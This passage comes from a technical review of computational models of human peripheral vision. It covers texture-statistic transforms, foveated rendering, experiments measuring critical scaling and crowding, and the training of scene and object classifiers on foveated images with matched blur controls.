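Even the second comparison leaves out the distortion from the encoder and decoder, because the reference had also been through them. On MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several resolutions, the references scored 0.86 on average against the original photographs. The experiment therefore shows that three people could not see the added texture at a scaling factor of 0.25 in these ten images, but not that they would have mistaken the output for the original photograph.

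### SideEye

In *SideEye*, Fridman, Reimer and colleagues (2017) used TTM to transform 1,000 photographs of scenes, then trained a network to turn each original into its TTM version, rather than choosing new statistics. The network has four convolutional layers. Its input has three colour channels and a fourth that gives each pixel's distance from the point of gaze, with zeros inside a foveal disc 64 pixels in radius. The network requires this fourth channel to distort the periphery more than the centre.

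They first checked that the network could learn a distortion that depends on eccentricity by training it on images whose blur increased away from the centre. On 1,000 new photographs, its pixel values differed from those of the correct blurred image by an average of 2.3. They then trained it on the TTM images. The network took an average of 0.7 seconds per image, compared with 4.2 hours for TTM. Part of this 21,000-fold speedup came from running the network on a GPU, while TTM ran as Matlab code that was hard to parallelise.

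Judging the output is harder than for blur, because TTM can produce many different images from one photograph, with no single correct one. Inside the fovea, where the image should not change, the average pixel difference was below 1.9. For the periphery, Fridman and colleagues compared the texture statistics of the network's output with those of the TTM image in each of TTM's pooling regions. The mean error was below 8% for each of the 1,000 test photographs.

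That low error shows that SideEye keeps roughly the right statistics, but not that it discards position. TTM adjusts its image until the statistics match those of the original, so a network that returned every photograph unchanged would also have a very small error on this measure. Checking that position is lost requires looking at the images. Fridman and colleagues inspected them and saw jumbled text and well-preserved textures, as in TTM images.

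SideEye's filters are 16, 8, 1 and 8 pixels wide, which limits how far it can move details. If the layers run at full resolution, as the description implies, each output pixel depends on a patch of the photograph only 30 pixels across, so SideEye can move a stroke by about 15 pixels. In an image 512 pixels wide, with the gaze at its centre and a scaling factor of 0.5, a pooling region near the edge is over 100 pixels across, and TTM can move a stroke from one side of it to the other.

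SideEye also contains no noise, so it always gives the same output for the same photograph and gaze position. Deza and colleagues regard this as a weakness in a model of metamers, since one image should have many metamers. It hardly matters to a designer who wants to see how a web page looks at a glance. Fridman and colleagues built the tool for such uses and computed each picture for 144 gaze positions, so that the sharp area follows the mouse pointer. They did not test the output with human observers. TTM has considerable behavioural support, but this applies to SideEye only to the extent that SideEye reproduces TTM accurately.

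### Real-time rendering

Computer graphics needs much faster transforms. Foveated rendering saves computing time in virtual reality by drawing full detail only where the user is looking. At 60 frames per second, a program has less than 17 milliseconds to produce each frame. Even without pooling regions, Huang and Belongie's style transfer with AdaIN took 98 milliseconds for an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

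The usual shortcut is to blur the periphery. *Beyond Blur* (Walton, dos Anjos and colleagues, 2021) replaces the blur with texture and takes 0.7 milliseconds per image of that size, compared with 0.5 for blur. The method uses no trained network. It splits the image with a steerable pyramid, measures the mean and variance of each filter's responses around every point, and gives noise the same means and variances. This is in effect AdaIN applied to hand-designed filters. It needs no learned decoder because the pyramid loses no information.

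Walton and colleagues' method matches no correlations, so strong contrasts may not line up along edges. They omit correlations because the storage required grows with the square of the number of filters, and they doubt that the visual benefit justifies it. In their user studies, people recognised patterns better with the new images than with blurred ones, and more often judged the new images to be consistent. These studies show an advantage over blur, but they do not show that the images are indistinguishable from the originals.

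Walton and colleagues also tried methods based on AdaIN, including the foveated texture transform, and could not get plausible metamers from them. They mention this only in passing, so it is unclear whether the method or the settings caused the failure. Their result conflicts with those from Deza and colleagues' three observers and is a reason to inspect the transform's output on any new set of images.

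Research since then has mostly used noise that takes little compute to generate. *Enhancing Foveated Rendering with Weighted Reservoir Sampling* (2025) describes adding fine detail back to the periphery as a recent direction in the field. Cantory, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Judder in Foveated Rendering with Phase-Shifted Noise*, write that deep-learning methods can generate metamers efficiently but often still don't meet real-time requirements. Their program starts with a blurred periphery and adds small striped patches, whose contrast it estimates from the detail that survives the blur.

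Peripheral vision is important for detecting motion, and Tariq and Didyk, in *Towards Motion Metamers for Foveated Rendering*, warn that lowering image quality in the periphery may make it harder for people to detect and judge movement. Cantory and colleagues use their striped patches to make motion look smooth when the computer draws too few frames. The program moves the stripes in every displayed frame, even when the scene behind them has not changed. In a pilot study with five people who worked in computer graphics, peripheral motion drawn at 30 frames per second looked smooth up to 31° per second with blur alone, and up to 51–59° per second with added noise.

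Unlike TTM, these programs restore the appearance of detail that the computer never drew, and they leave the larger shapes in the blurred image where they were. Imitating crowding requires scrambling those shapes as well. The method in *Beyond Blur* comes closer because it builds the periphery from noise. It is also fast: transforming a million training images would take about 12 minutes at 0.7 milliseconds each, compared with 12 days at one per second.

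Diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures by gradually removing noise, have also been used to create scenes that match what a viewer understood of a photograph. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, combine a blurred copy of the photograph with details from the places where the viewer looked, and generate a plausible scene within five seconds. Their 45 participants saw the original, then a blank interval, and then judged whether a second image, shown for a fifth of a second, was the same. A match means that the generated scene agrees with what the viewer understood and remembered, though it need not share any texture statistics with the original.

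### What the speed costs

Deza and colleagues' encoder loses detail before the transform adds any texture. Each of its channels has one value for every 8 by 8 pixels, and the decoder has to reconstruct the lost detail. Even the fovea, where *α* is 0, passes through both networks, so the sharp part of the output is a slightly compressed copy of the input. The coarse grid also affects pooling. At the width they used, 8 pixels span 0.4°. With a scaling factor of 0.25, a region 3° from the point of gaze is about 0.75° across, or roughly two grid positions. When the mean and standard deviation are computed over so few values, the transform can rearrange little, and much of the change in these regions may come from the decoder.

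The decoder's single pass also doesn't show whether the transform succeeded. An optimisation program calculates the remaining mismatch at every step, but with a fast transform someone has to measure it separately.

Brown and colleagues caution that statistics from trained networks have had far less behavioural testing as a model of peripheral vision than the classical statistics. The two kinds of model differ so much in their early stages that success with one does not carry over to the other. The channels of VGG-19 may also preserve information that helps a network recognise objects, which is not necessarily the information that survives in human peripheral vision.

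A fast transform with an adjustable scaling factor also makes it easy to distort images more than human peripheral vision does. Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, did this deliberately when preparing images to train scene-recognition networks. They used a scaling factor of 0.4, although people can distinguish the transform's output from the reference once the factor exceeds about 0.24. At 10° from the point of gaze, raising the factor from 0.24 to 0.4 widens each pooling region from 2.4° to 4°. By the calibration curve, it also raises *α* from about 0.65 to 0.86, which brings each region closer to pure texture.

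Deza and Konkle explain that smaller scaling factors made the crowding effects much weaker, and that they wanted to see whether training on grossly exaggerated distortions changes what networks learn. They consider the exact scaling factor unimportant because they did not compare their networks with human performance. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to make networks robust, but any benefit the networks gain may depend on a distortion that people would notice.

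The foveated texture transform was also a practical choice for them, because at one image per second it can process 100,000 images in about 28 hours. SideEye would have been faster, but nobody had tested it with observers when they chose. Setting the foveated texture transform's scaling factor to zero also produces images with the same compression as the distorted ones but none of the added texture, and SideEye has no equivalent setting.

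## Checking a transform against human observers

A peripheral transform should discard the information that people lose away from the point of gaze and keep the rest. Only experiments with people can establish whether it does, and vision scientists use two kinds. In the mongrel method, people do a task while looking straight at transformed images, and their accuracy is compared with that of people who see the originals in the periphery. In the metamer method, people keep their eyes on one point and try to tell images apart while the experimenter varies the scaling factor. The two methods support different sizes of pooling region, so the right size for a training set depends on what the images are for.

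### Doing a task on mongrels

Balas and colleagues explained the mongrel method by analogy with a program that recolours pictures to simulate colour blindness. Nobody can compare the simulated colours with a colour-blind person's experience, but someone with normal colour vision can try to read the numbers in a recoloured colour-blindness test. If this viewer fails on the same pictures as the colour-blind person, the program removes roughly the right information. People look directly at a mongrel for as long as they like, so their mistakes should come mainly from what the statistics left out.

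In the peripheral half of the experiment, three observers looked at a small cross while a target letter surrounded by flankers appeared 14° to the right for a quarter of a second. They then chose which of four possible letters the target was. The flankers varied across nine conditions and included bars, arcs, other letters and pictures of objects, which made some conditions much harder than others. Most of the letters were about 1° wide, with 3° between the centres of target and flanker, so a typical array was about 7° across, or half the eccentricity. The team treated each array as a single pooling region.

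Six other people sorted printed cards of the mongrels into four piles, according to the letter they thought the original had contained. Conditions that were hard in the periphery were mostly hard to sort too. Sorting accuracy explained 65% of the variance in peripheral accuracy across the nine conditions. On average, one peripheral observer's results explained 74% of the variance in another's, so sorting accuracy was almost as good a predictor as another observer's results.

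The experiment had only nine conditions, however, so the 95% confidence interval around that 65% is about 10% to 90% by the standard formula. The results show that the two kinds of difficulty are related, but they don't establish how closely.

Balas and colleagues also replaced the human sorters with a simple classifier, which classified the letter in each original array from that array's 1,384 statistics. The classifier's accuracy explained 64% of the variance in human peripheral accuracy. They had adjusted its noise and number of dimensions to fit the human data, so only its ranking of the conditions counts as a prediction.

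A mongrel made from four upright As contained an upside-down A. This predicts that, if the statistics accurately describe peripheral vision, people will have trouble noticing a real inverted A in a crowded group. In a pilot test, eight people looked for one about 10° from the point of gaze and were correct 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

### Visual search and scenes

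The same reasoning applies to visual search, in which people hunt for a target among other items. Searchers can look straight at the target if their peripheral vision can pick it out, but otherwise they have to inspect one part of the display after another. Rosenholtz's laboratory used mongrels to test this in 2012. People judged whether each mongrel came from a patch that contained the target, and search tended to be slow in the tasks where this judgment was hardest.

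Ehinger and Rosenholtz (2016), in *A general account of peripheral encoding also predicts scene perception performance*, tested whether a model that had predicted crowding and search could also predict how well people perceive outdoor scenes. Participants viewed photographs with their eyes fixed on one point and answered questions about the type of place, its layout, its geographic location and the objects in it. The model predicted their performance reasonably well, which suggests that people may not need a separate mechanism to understand a scene at a glance.

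Several other models of the information available in peripheral vision also predicted the answers reasonably well. Ehinger and Rosenholtz concluded that scene tasks alone may not be suitable for choosing between models. A beach remains recognizable under many distortions, so a transform that passes a scene test could still misrepresent letters or small objects. Crowded letters are a more demanding test because identifying them depends on how their strokes fit together.

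Even a demanding task tests only the information needed to do it. For example, someone can name the letter in a mongrel and still see at once that the image looks nothing like the original. The metamer method instead tests the appearance of the whole image.

### Measuring the critical scaling

To measure the critical scaling, the experimenter makes images at many scaling factors, shows them to observers in random order and fits a curve to their answers. The curve's two parameters are the critical scaling, where accuracy rises above chance, and the gain, which determines how high accuracy then climbs.

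Different photographs can have different critical values, but on the simplest pooling theory the visual system uses the same regions for all of them. Wallis and colleagues therefore define the value for the whole system as

$$s_{\text{system}}=\min_I\, s_{\text{crit}}(I)$$

where *s*crit(*I*) is the critical scaling for image *I*. If pooling with a factor of 0.5 really loses nothing that people can see, it should work for every photograph. A single photograph that needs smaller regions shows that 0.5 is too large.

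Freeman and Simoncelli first measured the critical scaling in 2011, with four observers. On each trial, the observer matched a third image to one of two images synthesised from the same photograph. The critical scaling was about 0.5, which matched both the scaling of receptive fields in area V2 and Bouma's rule. Many later researchers took this as evidence that crowding, V2 and visual appearance all depend on the same pooling regions.

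But the observers never saw the original photographs. Wallis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Freeman and Simoncelli's own program and added a comparison with the originals. Eight observers each saw three images in a row, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On some trials all three images were synthetic, and on others either the odd image or the matching pair was the original. The experiment used 20 greyscale photographs and eight scaling factors from 0.25 to 1.45. Ten of the photographs were "scene-like", with faces, text, buildings or other distinct objects, and ten were "texture-like", with large areas of material such as grass, gravel or fur.

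| Experiment | Observers | Images compared | Critical scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Simoncelli | 4 | Two synthetic | About 0.5 |
| Wallis and colleagues | 8 | Two synthetic | 0.28 for scenes, 0.37 for textures |
| Wallis and colleagues | 8 | Original and synthetic | 0.22 for scenes, 0.36 for textures |

At a factor of 0.5, every observer could tell original images from synthetic ones at rates well above chance. Lowering the factor from 0.5 to 0.22 reduces the width of a pooling region 10° from the point of gaze from 5° to 2.2°, and its area to about a fifth.

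The figure of 0.22 may still be too high. Observers could distinguish many scenes from their copies even at 0.25, the smallest factor at which the program could make images, so the estimate comes from extending the fitted curve below that point. For the two photographs that required the smallest factors, the curve gave about 0.14, and Wallis and colleagues suspect that the true values are even lower. They conclude that any image-independent pooling must use regions at least as small as the receptive fields in V1. At that size, a transform discards little beyond what earlier stages of vision have already lost.

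### Why two synthetic images are hard to tell apart

When observers compare two synthetic images, they can use only the features that differ between them. Suppose the original photograph shows a straight door frame. Both synthetic copies have wobbly frames because the statistics allow the edge to bend, but the wobbles differ. An observer has to remember which wobble belonged to which image after a brief view in the periphery. Comparing the original with a synthetic copy is much easier because only one frame is straight.

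In *A Foveated Model Of Visual Discrimination Based On Windowed Texture Statistics*, Kurzawski, Broderick and colleagues (2024) built a simulated observer that compares images by their texture statistics in pooling regions. They tested it on synthetic images that matched only simpler properties of the originals, with scaling factors above the critical value. Like the human observers, it distinguished a synthetic image from a natural one more easily than from another synthetic one. The natural image has texture statistics that neither synthetic image was made to match, so the synthetic images are closer to each other than to the original. This also explains why the foveated texture transform's critical scaling halved when one of the two images was the reference.

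Comparing two synthetic images is still useful in neuroscience because it isolates the features that a model leaves free to vary, which can help identify the stage of vision that discards them. But it does not show that people would mistake a transformed photograph for the original.

### The critical scaling belongs to a set of statistics

Broderick and colleagues measured critical scaling for two simpler models, using much larger images than earlier studies. One model averages only luminance (brightness) within each pooling region. The other also measures spectral energy, the amount of contour at each size and orientation. The luminance model's critical scaling was about a quarter of the energy model's. Average brightness captures so little about a region that the region has to be tiny before people stop noticing what is missing.

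A scaling factor therefore means little without the statistics it was measured with. A program that uses the 0.5 from Freeman and Simoncelli's experiment but matches only means and variances will produce much stronger distortion than the observers in that experiment saw.

The starting noise also affects the estimate. Broderick and colleagues began from white noise, which contains as much fine detail as coarse. They also tried pink noise, which has less fine detail, as photographs do. The resulting images had fewer visible flaws and looked more like the originals, so observers would probably have tolerated larger pooling regions. The team chose white noise because they wanted the smallest critical scaling, and white noise makes the images as different as the model allows. They acknowledge that pink noise is better for someone who only wants convincing images. Balas and colleagues had earlier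 started even closer to the original, from a blurred, noisy copy that kept each array of letters in place. They thought this made little difference to how hard the target was to identify.

People can fail to distinguish two images because the visual system discards the difference entirely, or because the difference survives but is too small to stand out from noise in the nervous system. A transform that hardly changes a photograph will pass a test with human observers for the second reason, so passing doesn't show what peripheral vision discards. When a reviewer asked Broderick and colleagues to separate the two explanations more clearly, they answered that none of their image pairs were physically similar. The large pixel-by-pixel differences make the first explanation more plausible, though the researchers agree that both kinds of loss affect the results.

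The study did not use eye tracking. The observers came from vision laboratories and had experience holding their gaze still, and each image appeared for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for most eye movements to help. A reviewer objected that an observer might already be looking at the wrong place when the image appeared, which would put part of the distorted periphery on the fovea, where flaws are easier to see. Some comparisons also rest on a single observer, who was an author. These weaknesses make the exact values less certain, but they are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference between two models under the same viewing conditions.

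### Why image content matters

When Wallis and colleagues had observers compare transformed photographs with the originals, pooling regions could be about 60% wider for texture-like photographs than for scene-like ones before observers noticed a difference. This should not happen if peripheral vision turned everything into the kind of texture the model describes, because observers would then not notice if a matching texture replaced either a face or a patch of gravel.

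Some of the difference could have come from failed synthesis. The program matched the statistics of scenes less well than those of textures, with an average error of 0.11 against 0.01. After Wallis and colleagues removed the four scenes with the largest errors, the two groups had similar errors, but the critical scaling for the remaining scenes was 0.24, well below the 0.36 for textures. The comparison also risked circularity, because they had sorted the photographs partly by how easily people spotted the distortions in a pilot experiment.

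A second experiment avoided that risk by using new photographs. Four observers compared an original with a version in which one circular patch, centred 6° from the point of gaze, had been converted to texture. When the patch covered something like grass or brickwork, observers performed close to chance even when its radius was nearly 5° and its edge almost reached the point of gaze. When it covered an object or a boundary between surfaces, they readily detected all but the smallest of the four patch sizes. Whether observers notice the change can therefore depend more on a region's content than on its eccentricity.

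Junctions between contours may explain part of this. A T-junction usually marks where one surface passes behind another. Across the 20 photographs in the first experiment, those with more T-junctions had lower critical scaling (a correlation of −0.54), and the correlation for L-shaped corners was −0.63. This pattern needs a separate test, because Wallis and colleagues looked for it after seeing their results, and photographs with many junctions also have many edges of other kinds. If it holds, texture statistics do worst at the places that show which object is in front. Anyone using a transform to study occlusion would then have to check that it preserves the cues people use.

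Broderick and colleagues used simpler models and found a different pattern, in which image content changed how accurate observers became at large scaling factors but not the critical scaling itself. Nobody has established whether the disagreement comes from the statistics, the photographs or the way the two teams measured the threshold. For now, a critical scaling measured on a few photographs is a poor guide to the value for other kinds of picture.

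### When extra flankers help

In some crowding displays, adding flankers raises accuracy, an effect called uncrowding. This is the main objection to pooling models, because under simple pooling, extra flankers should either lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

The standard demonstration uses a vernier: two vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. The observer reports whether the lower line is to the left or right of the upper one. The sketch below exaggerates the offset.

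```
One square      Seven squares

+----+          +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+
| |  |          |    | |    | |    | | |  | |    | |    | |    |
|  | |          |    | |    | |    | |  | | |    | |    | |    |
+----+          +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+ +----+
```

The vernier is easy to judge on its own. A square around it makes the task much harder, as crowding predicts, but people gradually improve again when the experimenter adds more squares on both sides. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues point out in *Beyond Bouma's window* that this influence extends far from the target. The whole row spans 17°, so the outermost squares are about 8.5° from the vernier. People can detect an offset of less than 200 seconds of arc, or about an eighteenth of a degree, in a vernier alone, yet their judgement depends on shapes more than 150 times that distance away. In displays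 with three rows of squares and stars, shifting the middle row sideways also changes performance strongly.

In 2019 Doerig and colleagues tested 12 models of crowding against 40 such displays, for which earlier experiments had measured human performance. Some models pool features locally, and others combine information from the whole visual field. The few that include a grouping step did best. This step decides which elements belong together and lets only members of the same group interfere with one another. For example, seven identical squares might form one group and leave the vernier on its own.

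The texture models largely failed to reproduce uncrowding. One applied Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics to the entire display as a single region. It produced strong crowding, but the vernier was even harder to see with seven squares than with one. Doerig and colleagues then started the synthesis from a blurred copy of the display, as Balas and colleagues had done. This made the images less distorted but did not change the result. TTM, which pools over fixed regions and has no grouping step, also largely failed.

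These tests have some weaknesses. Doerig and colleagues judged the texture models by looking at the synthesised images, without measuring the accuracy of independent observers. Balas and colleagues intended a single region to cover only an area the size of Bouma's window, not a row of squares 17° long. TTM was so slow that Doerig's team ran it on only some of the displays. Fixing these weaknesses probably wouldn't make the texture models pass, because a model needs only to make seven squares easier than one, and these models made them harder.

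### The case for keeping pooling

Rosenholtz, who co-wrote that comparison, defended pooling the same year in a review with Yu and Keshvari, *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* (2019). They argue that critics often reason from a model that averages one or two features, such as the tilt of a few lines. A model with about a thousand statistics behaves differently, and they think intuition is a poor guide to what it can do.

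People who try to name a crowded letter often report one of its neighbours, an error called substitution. A model based on correlations among many kinds of stroke can reproduce this error by placing a whole neighbouring letter where the target should be. It needs no separate substitution mechanism, because the correlations can preserve much of a letter's shape while losing its position. Some researchers instead concluded that the visual system keeps the letters intact and loses only their positions, because simple averaging should make people see a blend.

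The same argument applies to a finding about faces. People who could not report the expression of a crowded face in the middle of a group still took it into account when they judged the group's average expression. Critics argued that the visual system could not have lost the information if it influenced the average. Rosenholtz and colleagues reply that rich statistics can describe a set well but give little information about which member is which.

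Better performance in a crowding task may not always mean less crowding, because performance depends on every stage from the first filters to the final decision. For example, a target that differs from its flankers may be easier to locate. This helps the observer attend to the right item even if pooling discards just as much information. Some effects of similarity between target and flankers could come from such location cues.

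The reply shows that uncrowding and substitution do not rule out all pooling models by logic alone. It is less effective against the tests by Doerig and colleagues, who ran models with the full list of texture statistics instead of relying on intuition. A defender of pooling could still say that the squares help people in some way unrelated to the information the periphery keeps, or that a better list of statistics would preserve the vernier. Rosenholtz and colleagues claim only that pooling remains viable and leave the quantitative tests to future work.

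Vernier displays are also poorly suited to testing texture models, because the answer depends on one small feature of one object. The experiments in *Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision*, which had 98 participants in total, avoid this problem by using patches of texture as targets. In the main version of the task, two round patches appeared for 233 milliseconds, 12° to the left and right of the point of gaze. Either patch could be a scrambled version of the texture, with the same amount of contour at each size and orientation but without the correlations that Portilla and Simoncelli's program matches. Participants said which patch was scrambled, or that neither was.

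Most trials also had a ring of texture around each patch, which gave no information about the answer. In some of these trials the ring touched the patch, and in others a thin grey gap, usually half a degree wide, separated them. A gap is a segmentation cue, a sign that the patch and the ring are different things. Such cues changed how the ring affected performance. The researchers' version of the summary-statistic model, which computed statistics over a fixed window around each patch and compared the two sides, did not capture this change.

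The task was to detect the same statistics that the model uses, so an unsuitable target can't explain the failure. However, the result applies to only one implementation. Defenders of the theory have proposed that another pooling model might keep enough information about the gap for a later stage to separate patch from ring. Until someone builds that model and shows that it works, the evidence favours adding some form of grouping or segmentation.

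In displays where grouping helps people, training images made with a fixed-region transform are likely to lack information that human observers keep.

### What to check before training

The right scaling factor depends on what the images are for. The mongrel experiments support factors near 0.5 for predicting human errors with crowded objects, provided the program matches the full list of texture statistics. People will see that these images differ from the originals. For a photograph of objects to look unchanged in peripheral vision, the factor must be below about 0.22, and perhaps far below. A researcher who only wants a more robust network does not need to match either value.

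When a viewer moves closer to a foveated image, the pooling regions and their eccentricities grow together, so the scaling factor, which is their ratio, stays the same. Moving closer to a uniform image, however, increases the eccentricity it simulates. With a factor of 0.5, a region 80 pixels across corresponds to an eccentricity of 5° at 32 pixels per degree and 10° at 16 pixels per degree. Anyone who compares a network with people on uniform images has to show people the images at the intended size and recalculate the pixels per degree after shrinking the images to fit the network.

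The next check is whether the synthesis worked on the photographs used. Because scenes had about ten times the average error of textures in Wallis and colleagues' experiment, one average over a dataset can hide many failures. It is better to measure the error for each image and inspect the worst cases, especially those with text, faces or one object in front of another.

A small experiment with people can then test the transform on the task that the network will learn. One group names the objects in transformed images while looking straight at them. Another group names the objects in the originals at the matching eccentricity, while an eye tracker confirms where they look. The images should range from easy to very hard and include some displays in which extra flankers help. Nobody should see two versions of the same photograph, since the first could reveal the answer to the second. The experimenter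 should also test another transform, such as blur, on the same photographs. Ehinger and Rosenholtz found that several models can predict the same answers, so a good match between the two groups' answers is convincing only if the other transform produces a worse match.

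## Training networks on transformed images and choosing fair controls

If a network trained on texture-like images copes better with occlusion or clutter, the texture may be responsible, but any loss of peripheral detail might have the same effect, as might the slight compression that the transform applies to the whole image. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to train other networks on images that share some of these features and lack others. Deza and Konkle did this for the foveated texture transform, using three kinds of control image.

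### The two-stage model

Their two-stage model is

$$S(I)=g(f(I))$$

where *I* is a photograph, *f* is a fixed image transform (stage 1) and *g* is a convolutional network (stage 2) that gives a score to each possible answer. Training adjusts *g* but leaves *f* alone. If training could adjust both, it might simply weaken the distortion wherever that raised accuracy, and the experiment would no longer reveal how a network adapts to it.

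Deza and Konkle trained networks to classify scenes into 20 categories, such as aquarium, bedroom, forest path and skyscraper, from Places2, a public collection of photographs sorted by type of place. Each category had 4,500 images for training, 250 for monitoring progress and 250 for the final test, so every network trained on 90,000 images.

For stage 2 they used AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, and ResNet18, a later design with 18 layers. For each design, they used ten sets of random starting filters and trained one network from each set on each of four kinds of image, for a total of 80 networks. The four networks that shared starting filters received the training images in different orders. A difference that appears across ten sets and both designs is unlikely to come from the choice of starting filters.

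In an earlier version of the study, a programming error made every second run continue from the run before it, so the ten runs were not independent. Deza and Konkle retrained all the networks for the June 2021 revision and found the same general pattern.

Each network presumably received only one scrambled version of each photograph, since making new versions for each of AlexNet's 120 passes through the training set would have taken 125 days at one second per image. Deza and Konkle also left out augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or otherwise altering training images.

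### The four inputs

All the images first go through the transform's encoder and decoder, so they all have the same compression.

| Input | Centre of the image | Periphery |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Compressed only | Compressed only |
| Foveated texture | Same as reference | Scrambled into texture |
| Foveated blur | Same as reference | Blurred by a different amount in each ring |
| Uniform blur | Blurred | Blurred by the same amount as the centre |

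Comparing texture with the reference shows what the scrambling does, because the two kinds of image are otherwise the same. Comparing texture with foveated blur shows whether the kind of information loss matters, since both have a sharp centre and change over the same rings. Comparing the two blurred inputs shows the effect of foveation, because only one has a sharp centre.

Deza and Konkle also compare texture directly with uniform blur, to see how a foveated system and a non-foveated one perform with equal resources. This comparison is harder to interpret because the images differ both in the kind of information lost and in where it is lost, so either could explain a difference in accuracy.

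### Matching blur to texture

A blur control is fair only if the blur does about as much damage as the texture. Deza and Konkle set its strength with SSIM, the same measure of image similarity that Deza's team had used to calibrate the transform. Let *I*₀ be the reference version of a photograph, *I*ₜ its texture version and *B*ᵦ(*I*₀) the reference version after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of *β* pixels. They looked for the *β* at which

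$$\mathrm{mean}\,[\mathrm{SSIM}(B_\beta(I_0),I_0)]=\mathrm{mean}\,[\mathrm{SSIM}(I_t,I_0)]$$

over the images set aside for monitoring. For uniform blur the answer was 3.47 pixels. A blur of this strength halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every 18 or 19 pixels and leaves only about 2% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 8. For foveated blur, they repeated the search separately for each ring.

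On the test images, the average SSIM was 0.58 for texture, 0.57 for uniform blur and 0.58 for foveated blur. The scores match only on average, because one setting was used for all photographs and individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15.

Equal SSIM scores can also reflect very different damage. For a small patch whose average brightness has not changed, SSIM is approximately

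$$\frac{2\rho k}{1+k^2}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the original and distorted pixel values, and *k* is the contrast of the distorted patch as a fraction of the original contrast. Texture keeps the contrast but moves the details, so *k* is near 1 and the score is close to *ρ*. Blur leaves the details in place but flattens them, so *ρ* stays high and *k* falls. A scrambled patch with full contrast and a correlation of 0.58 gets the same score as a blurred patch with a perfect correlation and only 32% of its contrast.

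Other measures weigh the two kinds of damage differently. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixels at the same position, equals 1 + *k*² − 2*ρk* in units of the patch's variance. This gives 0.84 for the scrambled patch and 0.46 for the blurred one. Deza and Konkle's images show a similar ratio:

| Measure | Identical images | Texture | Uniform blur | Foveated blur | Most distorted |
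|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | Tie |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 977 | 459 | 507 | Texture |
| Mutual information | 7.39 | 1.40 | 1.86 | 1.84 | Texture |
| LPIPS | 0 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 | Blur |
| DISTS | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.35 | Blur |

Mutual information measures how well a pixel's value in one image predicts the value at the same place in the other, so it also falls when details move. LPIPS and DISTS compare a trained network's responses to the two images, and DISTS is designed to change little when one sample of a texture replaces another. By both of these measures, the texture input is the least distorted.

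The published MS-SSIM scores are doubtful. They are 0.20 for texture and 0.36 for both blurs, almost exactly the same as the DISTS scores, and the standard deviations are the same too. A low score means heavy distortion on MS-SSIM but light distortion on DISTS, so nearly identical scores lead to opposite conclusions. An MS-SSIM of 0.36 would also be surprising for images with an SSIM of 0.57, because blur changes an image less at the coarser resolutions that MS-SSIM includes. The DISTS scores are more credible because they agree with LPIPS. The MS-SSIM scores are most likely a copying error.

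Deza and Konkle acknowledge that their inputs are matched only by SSIM. LPIPS and DISTS give a different result, and they are probably a better guide to what stage 2 can still use, because they rely on features from a convolutional network and stage 2 is also one. However, they may favour this texture transform because it builds its textures from VGG features. If LPIPS and DISTS are the better measures, the blur networks' training images contained less usable information than the texture networks' did. Matching the inputs by LPIPS would require weaker blur, which would probably raise the blur networks' accuracy.

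### Accuracy on each network's own kind of image

Deza and Konkle first tested each network on new photographs that had gone through the same transform as its training images. The texture networks were about as accurate as the reference networks and more accurate than both kinds of blur network. This held for AlexNet and ResNet18. The paper graphs the results without giving exact percentages, so the size of the advantage over blur is uncertain.

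Scrambling the periphery therefore hurt these networks' performance only slightly, even though people can easily see the distortion. The task may partly explain this. Oceans, badlands and forest paths have distinctive materials, which texture statistics describe well, and the networks only have to choose among 20 categories.

Deza and Konkle also present a short proof that no network can exceed the reference network's accuracy. They argue that every other input is a distorted version of the reference image, so it cannot contain more information about the scene. This is correct for an ideal classifier that makes perfect use of its input, but a real network learns from a limited number of images and may rely on details that happen to accompany a category in the training set. If a transform removes these misleading details, accuracy on new images can rise despite the lost information.

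### When a blurred periphery helps

Pramod, Katti and Arun (2018), in *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition*, reported such a rise. They trained VGG-16, an object-recognition network, on about 500,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 object categories. People had drawn a box around the object in each photograph. The transform kept the image sharp at the centre of the box and blurred it more with distance from that point, based on measurements of the finest detail people can see at each eccentricity. They also trained other networks on steeper or shallower versions of this blur, and tested each network on images with the same level of blur it was trained on.

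| Blur, relative to human vision | Correct first guess on new images |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% |
| 1 (human) | 52.1% |
| 2 | 49.7% |
| 4 | 48.0% |

The network with human-like blur made more correct identifications and fewer false alarms than the full-resolution network. Pramod and colleagues suggest that sharp backgrounds contain shapes that resemble the wrong object, such as a traffic cone that a detector mistakes for a person. Blur removes many of these shapes but leaves the general setting, which helps identify the object.

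The network could also use the blur to locate the object, because the sharpest point is always at the centre of the box, even during testing. Pramod and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain, since steeper blur should then make the object stand out more and raise accuracy further. But steeper blur also destroys useful detail, and the two effects together could produce a peak in accuracy at a moderate level of blur. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out the location cue. Training a network with the same blur centred on a random point would help to settle the question.

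Each level of blur had only one network. The reported significance test compares accuracy across the 1,000 categories, so it does not measure how much accuracy would vary if the same network were retrained from a different start. The human-like network also reached 73.0% on its own training images, compared with 65.9% for the full-resolution network, so it may have benefited partly from a training run that happened to go well.

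The simulated viewing distance also matters because it determines how many degrees of visual angle the image spans, and so how much blur it receives. The researchers chose 120 cm because human-like blur gave the best accuracy there. At 90 cm, human-like blur still did better than blur twice or half as steep. But the network using it had the correct answer among its top five guesses 72.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full-resolution network.

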